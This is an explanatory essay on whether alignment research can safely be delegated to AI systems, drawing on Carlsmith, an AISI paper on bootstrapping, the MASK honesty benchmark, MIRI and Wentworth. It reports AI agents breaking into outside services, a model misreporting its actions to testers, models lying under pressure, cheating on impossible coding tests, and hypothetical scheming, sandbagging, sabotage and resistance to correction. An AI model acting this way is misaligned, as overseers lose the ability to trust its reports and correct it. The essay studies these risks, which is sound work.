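# Outsourcing alignment research to AI systems: when it is safe and when it is not

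## What alignment research is and which parts an AI could do

An AI system is aligned if it reliably pursues what the people responsible for it intend. Alignment research is the work of making AI systems aligned and checking whether they are. It covers training methods, tests of behaviour and attempts to read a system's internal workings. Until recently, people did this work. AI systems can now write code and run experiments, and developers have begun to give them some of the research meant to make later systems safe. An automated alignment researcher is an AI agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision) that proposes methods, runs experiments and reports results on an alignment problem.

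The main reason for delegating is speed. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith worries that AI labour will speed up the building of more powerful systems while safety work is still limited by a small number of slow human researchers. He proposes aiming for an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a phrase he takes from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. This is an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. It need not be superintelligent, and people could still check its work. Carlsmith distinguishes this from hand-off, where people no longer play a meaningful part in the safety or quality of the research.

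*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, sketches how the plan would run over time. Many copies of the current system, Agent N, work with human researchers on aligning its successor, Agent N+1. Together they produce an overall safety assessment, which uses all the evidence to estimate the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is high enough, the developers deploy Agent N+1, which then joins the workforce that assesses Agent N+2. This process, called bootstrapping, needs a first agent that isn't scheming and steps small enough that each agent can do the work of aligning the next.

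### Why researchers measure proxies

Alignment research has no measure of success as direct as a score on a mathematics test. Someone who wants a model to be better at mathematics can train it, count its correct answers to a set of problems, and adjust the training. Alignment researchers want to know whether a powerful system would do serious harm if it had the chance, and nobody can safely give it that chance to find out.

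Developers learn from the misbehaviour of present systems. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* lists several cases in which OpenAI's agents broke into outside services, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. After damage on that scale, a company can still investigate and change its methods. But if a system can do much greater harm, its developers might only discover that it is misaligned when it causes a catastrophe.

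Researchers work on alignment proxies, which are measurable things that stand in for alignment. Examples include honesty tests, experiments on models deliberately trained to misbehave, and signals read from inside the network. Someone must still infer from these proxies whether a model is aligned, and much of the disagreement about delegation is about who can do that well.

### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

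How much of the work an AI could take over depends in part on how anyone would know that it had done the work properly. Bowkis and colleagues, following Leike, place research tasks on a spectrum. A crisp task has clear criteria of success, on which experts reliably agree; proving a theorem is an example. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result, as when they read a paper and ask what follows from it. (Carlsmith sorts research a little differently, by whether people check it with a number, with the methods of ordinary science or by argument alone.)

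A task can be fuzzy and still easy to supervise. For example, people can easily tell whether a photograph shows a bus, even though it is hard to specify exactly what makes it a photograph of a bus. A hard-to-supervise task is a fuzzy task on which human judgement is both uncertain and systematically wrong. Bowkis and colleagues give an example from physics. In the nineteenth century, most physicists accepted that light travelled through a medium, the luminiferous aether, despite a lack of evidence for it. The Michelson-Morley experiment of 1887 and later Einstein's theory helped correct this error, which more opinions from physicists would not have done.

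### An example: does a model lie under pressure?

A single project can contain all of these. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) aims to measure whether language models, the systems behind chatbots, say things they believe to be false when a situation rewards it.

**Choosing the question.** Ren and colleagues began by objecting that developers cited scores on factual quizzes as evidence of honesty, although a model can raise such a score by knowing more. They therefore separate accuracy, which compares a model's beliefs with the truth, from honesty, which compares its statements with its beliefs. They define a lie as a statement that differs from the model's belief and is made with the intent that someone accept it as true. Their working definition of a belief is the answer a model gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it to deceive. They leave out lies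 of omission. None of these choices is clear-cut, and another competent team might have thought that withholding information was the more dangerous behavior and built a different test.

**Building the test.** The benchmark has 1,500 examples, of which the team keeps 500 back to detect whether developers have tuned their models to the public ones. Each example starts from a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). A pressure prompt then puts the model in a situation where the truth is inconvenient, and neutral prompts ask about the same fact with no pressure. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) gives a convenient list of the six kinds of situation:

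- misreporting a widely known fact;
- hiding a fact that the prompt supplied in private;
- standing by an earlier falsehood;
- inventing statistics;
- continuing a draft that already contains falsehoods;
- writing disinformation on request.

Writing a good pressure prompt is fuzzy work. The prompt has to be realistic, and it must not give the model new reasons to change its mind, because a false answer would then be an honest mistake. Ren and colleagues first tried generating these prompts automatically and got poor, repetitive ones, so they trained people to write them. AI systems then filtered what these people wrote and derived the propositions, neutral questions and correct answers from it. That division of labour reflects what models could do in early 2025. By May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues listed generating test environments as something AI agents do.

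To run the experiment, the researchers send the pressure prompt and record the model's statement. They ask the neutral question three times, and for yes-or-no propositions they add two indirect questions, to see whether the answers agree with one another. A second language model reads every reply and notes which answer to the proposition, if any, the reply asserts. For example, "all scientific evidence indicates" counts as asserting an answer, while "some people say" does not. An ordinary program then compares the statement with the belief. Sending prompts and comparing values are crisp tasks, and an AI agent could write and run the code. Deciding what a reply asserts is fuzzy, though people can supervise it. Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, and the automatic verdicts agreed with theirs 86.4% of the time.

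Across the ten models in the main list, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. In a wider set of 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate but, if anything, less honest, which supports measuring accuracy and honesty separately. The lying rates are now out of date. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's published test results, lists an honesty rate of 95.4% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model.

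The meaning of such a figure depends partly on the scoring. Ren and colleagues define the honesty score as one minus the share of lies, so an evasive reply counts the same as an honest one, and a model that evaded every question would score perfectly. None of the models they show was openly honest in more than 46% of cases.

A more basic difficulty is that a model may say something false in a test without trying to deceive anyone. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) illustrates this with a prompt from the MASK benchmark. The model is to play a secret service agent who guards classified documents under the White House and has covered up a breach. When the President asked whether everything was secure, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that it was and added stage directions about its posture and voice. MASK would count this as a lie.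 Smith and colleagues doubt that the model "believed" it was in the situation. It seems to have been writing fiction, and a novelist doesn't deceive anyone by writing a character who lies. When the researchers asked several models whether such prompts were likely in real use, the larger and newer ones mostly found them unconvincing, though the researchers admit that asking the question may itself plant the suspicion.

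Ren and colleagues tried to exclude obvious role-play, and they have some evidence that they succeeded. After GPT-4o had answered under pressure, they removed the pressure and asked it whether it had told the truth. Its replies matched their labels in 83.6% of cases. But a model that had been playing a role would also say afterward that its statement was untrue. The check shows that the model can tell the statement was false, but it doesn't settle whether the model meant anyone to believe it.

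The ambiguity also affects good scores. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one of several studies to borrow MASK's prompts, examines how models respond to signs of testing. It uses MASK because the prompts give a model a plausible reason to remark on being tested.

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would elsewhere. A researcher who sees only the test will then always overestimate how well the model behaves, which makes interpreting the result hard to supervise as well as fuzzy.

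**Deciding whether to release.** For a while, xAI required a dishonesty rate below 50% on the MASK benchmark before deployment, a rule included in its December 2025 safety framework (xAI, 2025). Eight of the ten models in Ren and colleagues' list would have passed. xAI conceded in the same document that a system may change its behaviour if it can recognise a test. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, written about an earlier version with the same rule, objected that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment".

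Even with a number, xAI had room for discretion. The LessWrong copy of *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes a report in which xAI reasoned that a coding model's MASK results raised no serious concern because few people would use it as a general assistant. The framework xAI (2026) adopted in June has no MASK threshold, and the final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence".

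Other developers decide in much the same way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 bases its assessment partly on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, an earlier and at least equally capable model. The company had judged that Fable 5 posed very low alignment risk, and it found no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5. Any mistake in the earlier judgment would therefore carry over to the later one. In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because, the company's head of safety systems said, it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Associated Press, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). According to Engadget, the model had done poorly on tests of following instructions and had misreported its own actions to testers. In November Anthropic put off a release by six weeks, with a further delay possible if the company was "not satisfied" with its progress by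 January (Johnson, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026).

Deciding to hold a model back is easier than deciding to release it, because one bad result can justify holding it back. To release a model, someone has to conclude from many good results that nothing important is missing. Bowkis and colleagues count this judgment among the tasks that are hard to supervise, and they expect AI agents to take it on last. In the early stage they describe, agents improve scores, build tests and monitor other models, while people set the targets and assemble the safety assessment. Later, agents also propose research directions and measures of success and draft the safety assessments, while people review the results much as a funding body reviews the work it has paid for.

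### How delegation can end badly

A scheming AI could sabotage the research. In the honesty project, it might write pressure prompts that its successor will pass. It might also sandbag, which means deliberately doing worse work than it can, for example by withholding its best ideas for detecting lies.

Delegation can also fail to produce a solution in a way that people recognize, so they can still decide to stop. Ren and colleagues tried to make two small models more honest by adding an instruction to tell the truth and, separately, by adjusting the models' internal representations. Each method improved honesty by between 6.6% and 13.1%, but they reported that plenty of lying remained. Carlsmith gives practical reasons why delegation might fall short, such as too few expert examples to learn from, or too little time, staff and computing power.

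The remaining possibility is that the work is wrong and people believe it, which can happen without sabotage. An AI might build an honesty test in good faith from prompts that every model recognises as a test, report excellent scores, and convince its reviewers. Reward hacking, which is raising the score without doing what the score was meant to measure, can also produce wrong results that people believe. It is common enough in current systems. Bowkis and colleagues cite a result in which Claude Opus 4.7, given coding tasks that were impossible to complete, tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time.

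The main proposed remedy for weak human judgement is scalable oversight, a family of methods that use AI to help people judge work they could not judge alone. In debate, two AI systems argue against each other, so that a person may be able to decide which is right by checking one decisive step. In task decomposition, people judge smaller, easier pieces of a task, and a procedure combines their answers.

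These facts have led to three views on delegation. The first is that people must understand a problem before they delegate it, because otherwise they cannot recognise a solution. The second is that delegating early is the best way for safety work to keep pace with rapidly improving AI systems. The third, defended by Bowkis and colleagues, is that even honest AIs can produce research that is falsely reassuring. The three views differ on whether people can judge research they could not have done, whether AIs that succeed on problems that can be scored will also succeed on those that can't, whether the AI's motives can be trusted, and whether one generation of AI can vouch for the next.

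## The view that people must understand a problem before handing it over

Years before AI systems could do research, Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, tried to work out which parts of it people should do themselves. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI systems smarter than people. They expected that AI would one day rival people at scientific inference and planning, which would make "outsourcing computer science labor" to it possible. They therefore looked for problems that nobody could safely outsource. (They also wanted problems that allowed progress straight away, that few others were studying, and that mattered for aligned systems in particular.)

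They gave two reasons why delegating a problem might be unsafe. The AI may have an incentive to do the work badly, and people may not know exactly what they are asking for. Each reason can be used to test whether to hand over a piece of work.

### The incentive test

Soares and Fallenstein observe that nearly all goals are easier to achieve with more resources. A capable AI whose goals differ from its programmers' would therefore have reason to take resources that people are using. It would also have reason to stop the programmers from changing its goals, because after a change it would no longer pursue its current ones. Deceiving the programmers could help with both. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that nobody can safely give any AI problem to a highly intelligent agent with incentives like these.

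Their main example is error-tolerant design, the problem of building an AI that lets people correct it after they have made a mistake. If developers give this problem to an agent that would resist correction, the agent has a reason to offer a solution that looks good but fails, because they could use a working solution on the agent itself.

They contrast this with computer vision. An automated engineer that sees poorly could still do good work on vision, because an agent with almost any goal would benefit from seeing better. This gives the engineer a reason to try hard, but it doesn't make the engineer safe. It may still have reasons to deceive the people it works for, and it could hide something harmful in the code. Strictly, a deceptive agent fails the test even on computer vision, though it has much less to gain there from doing the job badly.

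Soares and Fallenstein expect that penalising deception would fail, because the agent would look for ways to mislead people that fall outside the programmers' definition. They want a design in which the reason to deceive never arises, but they found that hard to achieve even in a toy problem about an agent with a shutdown button. The agent has a reason to get the button pressed if it expects to do better by its own standards that way, and a reason to keep people away from the button if it expects to do worse. A proposal called utility indifference adjusts the agent's preferences so that it expects to do equally well either way, but they considered this only a partial solution.

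The result of the test depends on the agent as well as the task. An agent with no reason to deceive anyone would pass on every task, including error-tolerant design. But to get such an agent, developers would already need some error-tolerant design, or good luck. Soares and Fallenstein were also reasoning about goals in general, with no capable agents to observe. Whether real systems have these incentives is partly an empirical question.

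### The understanding test

An honest AI can still do the wrong work if people give it the wrong task. Soares and Fallenstein think it would be risky to delegate a crucial task without a solid theoretical understanding of what the task is. Their example is Bayesian inference, the standard way to revise a belief in the light of evidence. The rule is:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(H) is one's confidence in a hypothesis H before seeing the evidence E, and P(H | E) is one's confidence after seeing it. P(E | H) is how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, and P(E) is how likely the evidence is overall.

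Suppose that 1% of people have a disease. A test detects 90% of cases but also comes out positive for 9% of healthy people. Among 1,000 people, 9 of the 10 who are ill will test positive, and so will about 89 of the 990 who are healthy. Someone with a positive result therefore has about a 9% chance of being ill (9 out of 98), though people could easily guess something closer to 90%.

The exact calculation takes too long when there are many hypotheses, so programs use approximations. Soares and Fallenstein think people could ask a highly intelligent system for better ones. The rule determines the right answer, and people can compare an approximation with it on small problems. Before probability theory existed, people could only have asked for good ways to revise their confidence. An AI might have replied with a method that gives 90% in the disease example, and they might well have been satisfied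 with it.

Soares and Fallenstein make the same point about chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play it, because chess moves, unlike the steps of a calculation, don't follow necessarily from one another. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could play perfectly in principle, by following every possible sequence of moves to the end of the game and working backward from the results. No computer can search all these sequences, but practical chess programs rely on the idea. In a 2015 post, *MIRI's Approach*, MIRI argued that someone who still lacked this idea would not be ready to write a practical chess program.

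The same post describes MIRI's chosen problems as ones that people could not safely delegate "unless we had first solved them ourselves". Its example is how to program a computer the size of Jupiter to make as much diamond as possible. Programmers would know, in principle, how to make the computer raise a score that came out of an indestructible box. It could try every hypothesis about what produces the score, keep those that fit its observations, and choose the actions that those hypotheses predict will score well. But a hypothesis that only predicts a score has no part labelled as carbon atoms, so the program could not use it to count the diamond. Unlimited computing power would not help, which MIRI took as a sign that a basic idea was missing.

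MIRI argues that testing cannot always make up for missing theory. Its example is a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The search turned the tracks on the circuit board into a radio receiver that picked up and amplified the signal from a nearby computer. If Bird and Layzell had tested their designs in a simulation that left out radio waves, they would not have learned that this could happen.

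Jacob Cannell, a commenter on the post, thought MIRI was asking for more theory than engineers need. He pointed out that computer graphics is full of approximations that people judge by experiment. He thought safety could work the same way, with developers starting from a population of childlike AIs, keeping the safest designs, and continuing to test as the systems grew. Nate Soares replied that the builders of 1970s expert systems, which reasoned from hand-written rules, could also have said that the world was too messy for theory. Then Judea Pearl and others worked out how to represent uncertain causes and effects mathematically, which made a whole class of improvised methods obsolete. Cannell answered that this theory had replaced expert systems in only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis, and that neural networks were now replacing them almost everywhere.

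Cannell was right about how people would build capable systems, but the history he cites is weaker evidence about safety. When a program misreads photographs, its developers can see the mistakes and correct them. MIRI was worried about flaws that don't appear during testing.

The chess example also partly supports delegation. Poe didn't think of Shannon's method, but he could probably have followed an explanation of it and tried it on noughts and crosses. An AI might likewise supply a missing theory that people could then learn. This would work for chess because everyone already agrees on what counts as winning. But in alignment, the missing theory includes an account of what counts as success, and people might accept a persuasive account that was wrong.

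### How much people would have to do first

Soares and Fallenstein wrote that early smarter-than-human systems could take over the design of safer and more reliable ones, if people could trust the research well enough. People would then not have to solve everything themselves, and would concentrate on what they must understand to build a "minimal reliable generally intelligent system". Such a system is close to Carlsmith's proposed alignment MVP, although the MVP need only match the best human experts.

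Given that concession, the disagreement is mostly about how much people must understand first. Soares and Fallenstein named six topics for people to work on, including how to make decisions, how to reason about mathematical facts one hasn't had time to work out, and how a machine could learn what people value. Someone who favours early delegation might think a reliable first system needs much less. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged that practice has often come before theory, and claimed only that certain insights must come first where mistakes can kill people. In its 2015 post, MIRI also expected machines to take over many technical problems eventually. It made an exception for reliable reasoning, because it is hard to trust an unreliable reasoner to design that.

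### Wentworth's client and expert

In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, John Wentworth (2023) makes a non-mathematical case for understanding first, based on the ordinary experience of hiring an expert. He begins with a comedy sketch in which a client asks for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert explains that nobody can draw them, but the client concludes that it is possible in principle.

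Wentworth argues that people who commission work on a subject they know little about may ask for something incoherent or leave out what matters, so even a well-meaning expert has to guess what they want. Hiring a better expert doesn't solve this problem, because the client is the one who lacks knowledge. Wentworth therefore thinks that most proposals for automating alignment research address the wrong problem. They aim to make the AI a better expert or to keep it from deceiving anyone, but they don't improve the understanding of the people instructing it.

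The client also has to interpret the answer. Wentworth imagines someone asking GPT-3, an early language model, whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has just proposed. The model continues with whatever text would probably follow such a question on the internet. A colleague with tools for reading the network's internals confirms that it is only predicting text and isn't trying to deceive them, so their boss decides to trust the answer. The colleague is right, but nobody notices that the model's reply has nothing to do with whether the plan is good. Wentworth expected real mistakes to be subtler than this one.

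Choosing an expert also takes some expertise, because people without it can't tell a real expert from a confident amateur. Wentworth quotes the programmer Paul Graham's observation that people without taste can't recognise a good designer. Developers face a similar choice when they decide which behaviour to train into an AI. They often have people rate a model's answers, then train it to produce more of what the raters like. Raters who can't tell expert thinking about alignment from an imitation will reward both.

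Finally, clients may not realise that any of this has gone wrong. Engineers usually improve things by seeing what fails and fixing it, but a client who believes the work has succeeded sees nothing to fix.

Better interfaces could help a little. Wentworth recalls an aircraft with identical levers for the flaps and landing gear, placed side by side, so pilots kept pulling up the landing gear as they came in to land. A small rubber wheel on the landing-gear lever solved the problem. But the person who added the wheel knew which mistake to prevent, and someone designing an interface for alignment research would need to know that too. So Wentworth advises people who hope to delegate alignment to become more expert in it themselves, specifically in aligning systems much smarter than people. They needn't become complete experts, because every improvement in their understanding makes them somewhat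 better at spotting errors.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, thinks the client's position is worse than this, because a capable AI would exploit the client's mistakes. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe, he points out that human raters make systematic errors. Some answers get high ratings only because of these errors, so an AI that learns to produce highly rated answers also learns where raters go wrong. As the AI gets better at finding such answers, high ratings become less reliable evidence that an answer is good.

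Yudkowsky does not think the same problem arises when an AI learns facts. False beliefs lead to wrong predictions, which training corrects, but a system with the wrong goals can behave perfectly in every test, so nothing corrects it. He therefore expects AI systems to become good at science more reliably than they become aligned, which would leave developers with very able researchers they had no reason to trust.

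He also doubts that people can protect themselves by inspecting what the AI produces. It will consider options they would never think of, and its outputs will have consequences in a world nobody fully understands. He argues that people could foresee all the effects of its plans only if it were much weaker than they are in that field. He is mainly thinking of a "pivotal act", something powerful enough to stop anyone else from building a catastrophic AI. MIRI's list includes, among the things that do not exist, an AI plan that could accomplish this and that people could safely check first.

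This argument is weaker for some kinds of research. A mathematician can check every line of a proof she would never have found, without predicting its effects on the world. The argument is stronger for a safety assessment, which is a claim about what a system will do after release. Much alignment research falls between the two. For instance, an experiment may be easy to repeat, but whether its results apply to a more capable system may remain a matter of opinion.

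Yudkowsky put the objection more simply in a later comment on *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, a post in favour of eventually handing safety work to AI systems. He asked how people who can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could get an AI whose arguments they should trust. He imagined the funder Open Philanthropy training an AI in 2020 to find the flaws in its belief that human-level AI would arrive around 2050. If Open Philanthropy ran essay contests on its own mistakes, and the judges always gave the prize to someone who said the danger was even smaller than Open Philanthropy thought, an AI trained on those verdicts would learn to give reassuring answers. Yudkowsky added that MIRI would have the same problem if it trained an AI on its own judgments.

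The post suggested a way around it. Developers would start with an AI that faithfully imitates a top researcher doing three months' work. Copies of it would then build an imitation of the same researcher doing six months' work, and so on in small steps. Yudkowsky replied that an AI able to imitate him would already be dangerous. The author accepted that it might be, and said that most of what people needed to do was prevent that danger in the first systems.

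When pressed, the author said that in practice he expected developers to train the AI mostly on problems with checkable answers. Another commenter pointed out that the AI's good performance would then have to carry over to problems without checkable answers. The author added that the AI should learn how reasonable people change their minds in response to evidence, so that with enough time it could improve on their present opinions. This addresses the essay contest problem, because people can often see that someone is ignoring a counterexample even when they don't know the right conclusion. But it would not help if the judges were as biased about reasoning as about conclusions.

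### Whether checking is easier than doing

Wentworth and Yudkowsky both rely on the claim that people are poor judges of work they could not do. Jonathan Paulson objected in a comment on Wentworth's post that the argument "proves way too much". Most white-collar jobs exist because people can hand mental work to others, which is possible because it is often easier to be confident that work is right than to do it.

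Wentworth replied that most successful outsourcing is one of three kinds. In the first, the person commissioning the work could have done it themselves, like a software manager who used to program. In the second, the real aim is to keep up appearances. In the third, the product is standard, like a simple will, and other experts can tell when someone has botched it. He noted that patients are easy to fool with placebos, but other doctors have some idea of which treatments could work.

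Paulson offered the counterexample of Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, who could not design an iPhone alone, and neither could anyone else. Wentworth answered that a leader needn't be able to do all the work, but must be able to do any given piece of it, apart from the standard parts. He guessed that Steve Jobs could do this but Cook could not, and that this was a major reason why Apple had produced nothing as important since. He added that Boeing has no such leader, so its planes are probably far from the best possible. This evidence is thin, because a company's fortunes change for many reasons after a change of leader, and Wentworth acknowledged that Boeing's planes do fly.

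A pseudonymous commenter, DirectedEvolution, gave a more useful account, in which non-experts can buy expert work if the result is easy to evaluate, they can offer a believable reward, and some group of experts can produce it. President Kennedy would not have needed to understand rockets to tell whether astronauts had landed on the Moon and come back. Louis XV had plenty of money to pay for a smallpox vaccine but no standard way to find out whether a medicine worked. DirectedEvolution agreed with Wentworth that alignment is currently in Louis XV's situation.

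Another commenter, Simon Fischer, brought up software, since customers can click around a program and see whether it does what they asked for. Wentworth's uncle, who was in the septic business, had paid someone to write an app to track his customers. He could see that the app was slow and full of bugs, but he couldn't tell which developers were competent, and he couldn't afford to keep paying for whole apps until he found one. Fischer didn't think a shortage of money supported so general a claim. He seems to be right, since the uncle did recognise the failure, and someone with more money could have tried again.

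Fischer also joked that Wentworth's reasoning would prove that P equals NP, meaning that a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Whether this is true is an open question, but most computer scientists think it isn't. A large sudoku, for example, can take a very long time to solve, but a completed grid is easy to check. Wentworth replied that such problems come with an exact specification, while outsourcing in practice tends to fail because the specification doesn't match what the client wants or because the expert has misunderstood it. Fischer mostly agreed. He concluded that delegating alignment is difficult because people can't yet specify or verify a solution, and that checking may still be easier than solving in general. Wentworth called this fair and said he was less sure that he had identified the right mechanism.

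Fischer's version is more defensible than Wentworth's original claim because it allows that people can benefit from experts they could not replace, and it explains why alignment might be an exception. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who later reviewed the post, gave another reason to think people can recognise good ideas. If they could not, someone who fully solved alignment would be no more convincing than someone with a wrong solution, which she doubts. She thought delegation could be of some use if developers moved one step at a time, spent a long time on each proposal, and had strong protection against deception, which nobody yet knows how to build. Wentworth still gives great weight to the difficulty of verifying solutions. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he guesses that he and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagree mostly because Christiano believes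 verification is generally easy.

An AI might be able to help people with the checking. DirectedEvolution gave ChatGPT a description of a known alignment problem, in which an AI guards a vault and people want it to tell them when the sensors are unreliable. ChatGPT proposed some solutions and then ways a misaligned AI could defeat them. DirectedEvolution said none of this was new, but a person could evaluate the ideas as they would a human contestant's. Wentworth rejected the more general plan of outsourcing the verification and then verifying the verification plan, saying that the client in the sketch should stop inventing such schemes and draw some lines on paper.

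A commenter called Dalcy also suggested a test that people could learn from. They could train an AI only on material from before a scientific breakthrough, such as Shannon's theory of information, and see whether it reaches the same result, which the judges would already know. Dalcy admitted that there may be too few good historical examples, and that an AI might pass without being good at new problems.

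### Whether the argument counts equally against human researchers

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, accepted for the sake of argument that people are too incompetent to recognise a good idea about alignment. In that case, he wrote, they won't solve the problem without AI either, so their incompetence is no reason to prefer doing the research themselves.

Wentworth answered that people who want to outsource alignment are usually trying to avoid its hard problems, so they understand less than people who work on those problems. He made a better reply to DirectedEvolution, who had raised a similar point. He agreed that if people know too little to delegate alignment today, they also know too little to solve it today, but argued that they learn by doing research, which lets them judge more of the work they might later hand over.

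This answers Byrnes as long as delegation interferes with learning, which it may not. Researchers could also learn by reading and criticising an AI's proposals, perhaps faster than they would alone. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, objected to Wentworth's description of people like him. He wanted researchers to work on alignment now, partly so that they would be better able to automate it later. He thought that if today's researchers would succeed given much more time, they would also be reasonably likely to succeed with the help of many AIs of roughly human ability. He acknowledged that future research might require skills that today's researchers lack, which would leave them unable to assess it.

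Wentworth called Karnofsky a good role model. By that point the two disagreed less about what researchers should do now than about how likely that work is to be enough. James Payor raised a more practical worry that people with no promising approach of their own were using the prospect of delegation to justify building dangerous technology faster.

Byrnes's comparison also leaves out that an AI researcher might deliberately mislead people about its work, which people don't usually have to worry about with human colleagues. Another commenter, aysja, observed that delegation plans need an AI clever enough to solve new scientific problems but not clever enough to deceive people successfully, and wondered whether any such level of ability exists.

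### Which tasks each test leaves open

Applied strictly, the incentive test rules out giving any AI research to a capable agent that has reasons to deceive, and allows giving it to an agent that has none. The test becomes more useful if one also considers what the agent would gain by doing a particular job badly. The understanding test applies no matter how honest the agent is. The table applies both tests to some tasks from the 2014 agenda and the honesty project.

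| Task | Would a deceptive AI gain by doing it badly? | Do people know what they are asking for? |
|---|---|---|
| Improving computer vision | Usually not, though it could hide something in the code | Yes, they can score the answers |
| Finding faster approximations to Bayesian inference | Usually not | Yes, the exact rule sets the standard |
| Running an honesty test on another model | Yes, if it wants that model to pass | Yes, once they have defined a lie |
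| Deciding what an honesty test should count as a lie | Yes, it could leave out the lies it means to tell | Partly, since competent researchers disagree |
| Designing an AI that accepts correction | Yes, people could use the design on it | Only roughly |
| Judging whether the next system is safe to release | Yes, if it wants the system released | Only roughly |

Some work remains usable even if the AI is deceptive. People who have chosen a mathematical statement can accept a proof of it from anyone, if they or a reliable program can check every step. They can also take suggestions, because a bad idea does little harm if they can reject it. Neither the proofs nor the suggestions help much in deciding which statement is worth proving.

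Under the tests, people can hand over most of the coding and experimenting to an honest AI, but not the decisions about what to measure and what the results mean. Carlsmith is optimistic about automating research that people can check by experiment or formal proof, and hopes that doing a great deal of this research would help to automate the conceptual work safely. Wentworth would expect this to succeed only to the extent that the people in charge had worked on the conceptual problems themselves.

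## The view that early delegation is the best way to keep pace

Supporters of early delegation can agree with Wentworth that people would judge AI research better if they understood alignment better first, but they doubt that people will have time to reach that understanding. AI systems are already speeding up the work of building their successors, so safety research that continues at human speed would fall further behind with each generation. Supporters therefore want to give AI systems as much safety research as possible, as soon as the systems can do it.

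### How the plan developed

In 2022, Leike, then working on alignment at OpenAI, proposed the alignment MVP, a system just capable and aligned enough to speed up alignment research. He chose this smaller goal because he thought people might not be able to find a complete solution on their own. The system would not need access to the open internet, and it would not have to tell people everything it knew, as long as it sometimes told them something useful. At the time, researchers had more promising projects than people to work on them. With an AI that could do the work, an organisation could get more alignment research by buying more computing power.

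Leike also imagined asking a model for a million ideas and keeping the best. That works only if someone can recognise the best one, and he thought people often could. He told 80,000 Hours that "evaluation is easier than generation for a lot of tasks", including alignment research. Yudkowsky's objection is strongest here, because nobody could read a million proposals. An AI would do most of the sorting, and the idea rated highest is more likely than most to have been overrated by mistake.

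OpenAI adopted the plan in July 2023. It wrote that its existing methods "rely on humans' ability to supervise AI" and would therefore fail on systems much smarter than people. It set out to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an AXRP podcast interview, describes how the company's new Superalignment team planned to build this researcher first and then use it to solve the rest of the problem. The team, led by Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, gave itself four years to align superintelligent systems.

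OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. In May 2024 both leaders left and the company dissolved the team. Leike, who moved to Anthropic, wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. These events don't show whether the technical plan would have worked, but they are a reason to be careful about promises of resources.

Other companies had similar plans. By 2025 both Google DeepMind and Anthropic included some form of bootstrapping in their approach to safety. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described the company as "delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems". That September, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI reported strong progress toward an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which would set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision. In 2023 OpenAI had wanted an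 AI researcher for alignment. The 2026 goal is a general AI researcher, which OpenAI expects to advance both "deep learning and alignment", in words quoted by The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

In its June report, Anthropic considers full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without people. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said that whether anyone could solve alignment in that case was "something we are least certain about", and that rare cases of misalignment could compound.

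### Carlsmith's argument for going through an MVP

Carlsmith compares two routes to an aligned superintelligence, meaning a system far more capable than any person. On one route, people do all the research themselves. On the other, they build an alignment MVP and continue with its help. The core of his argument is short:

1. Building an alignment MVP is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence.
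2. So if people could work out how to build an aligned superintelligence by themselves, they could also work out how to build an MVP.
3. If they could finish the job by themselves, they could also finish it with the MVP's help.
4. So the route through the MVP is open whenever the humans-only route is open.

The first premise is hard to deny, because an aligned superintelligence could do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Carlsmith adds that people might be able to build an MVP that could help them design an aligned superintelligence, even if they could not design one on their own.

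He also thinks the MVP route is probably faster, because he expects an MVP to be much easier to build than an aligned superintelligence, though he acknowledges that people can dispute this. He points out that nobody expects people to build superintelligence directly anyway. The usual expectation is that they will automate more and more AI capabilities research and that the automated researchers will do the rest, so it would be odd to plan for alignment as if that help did not exist.

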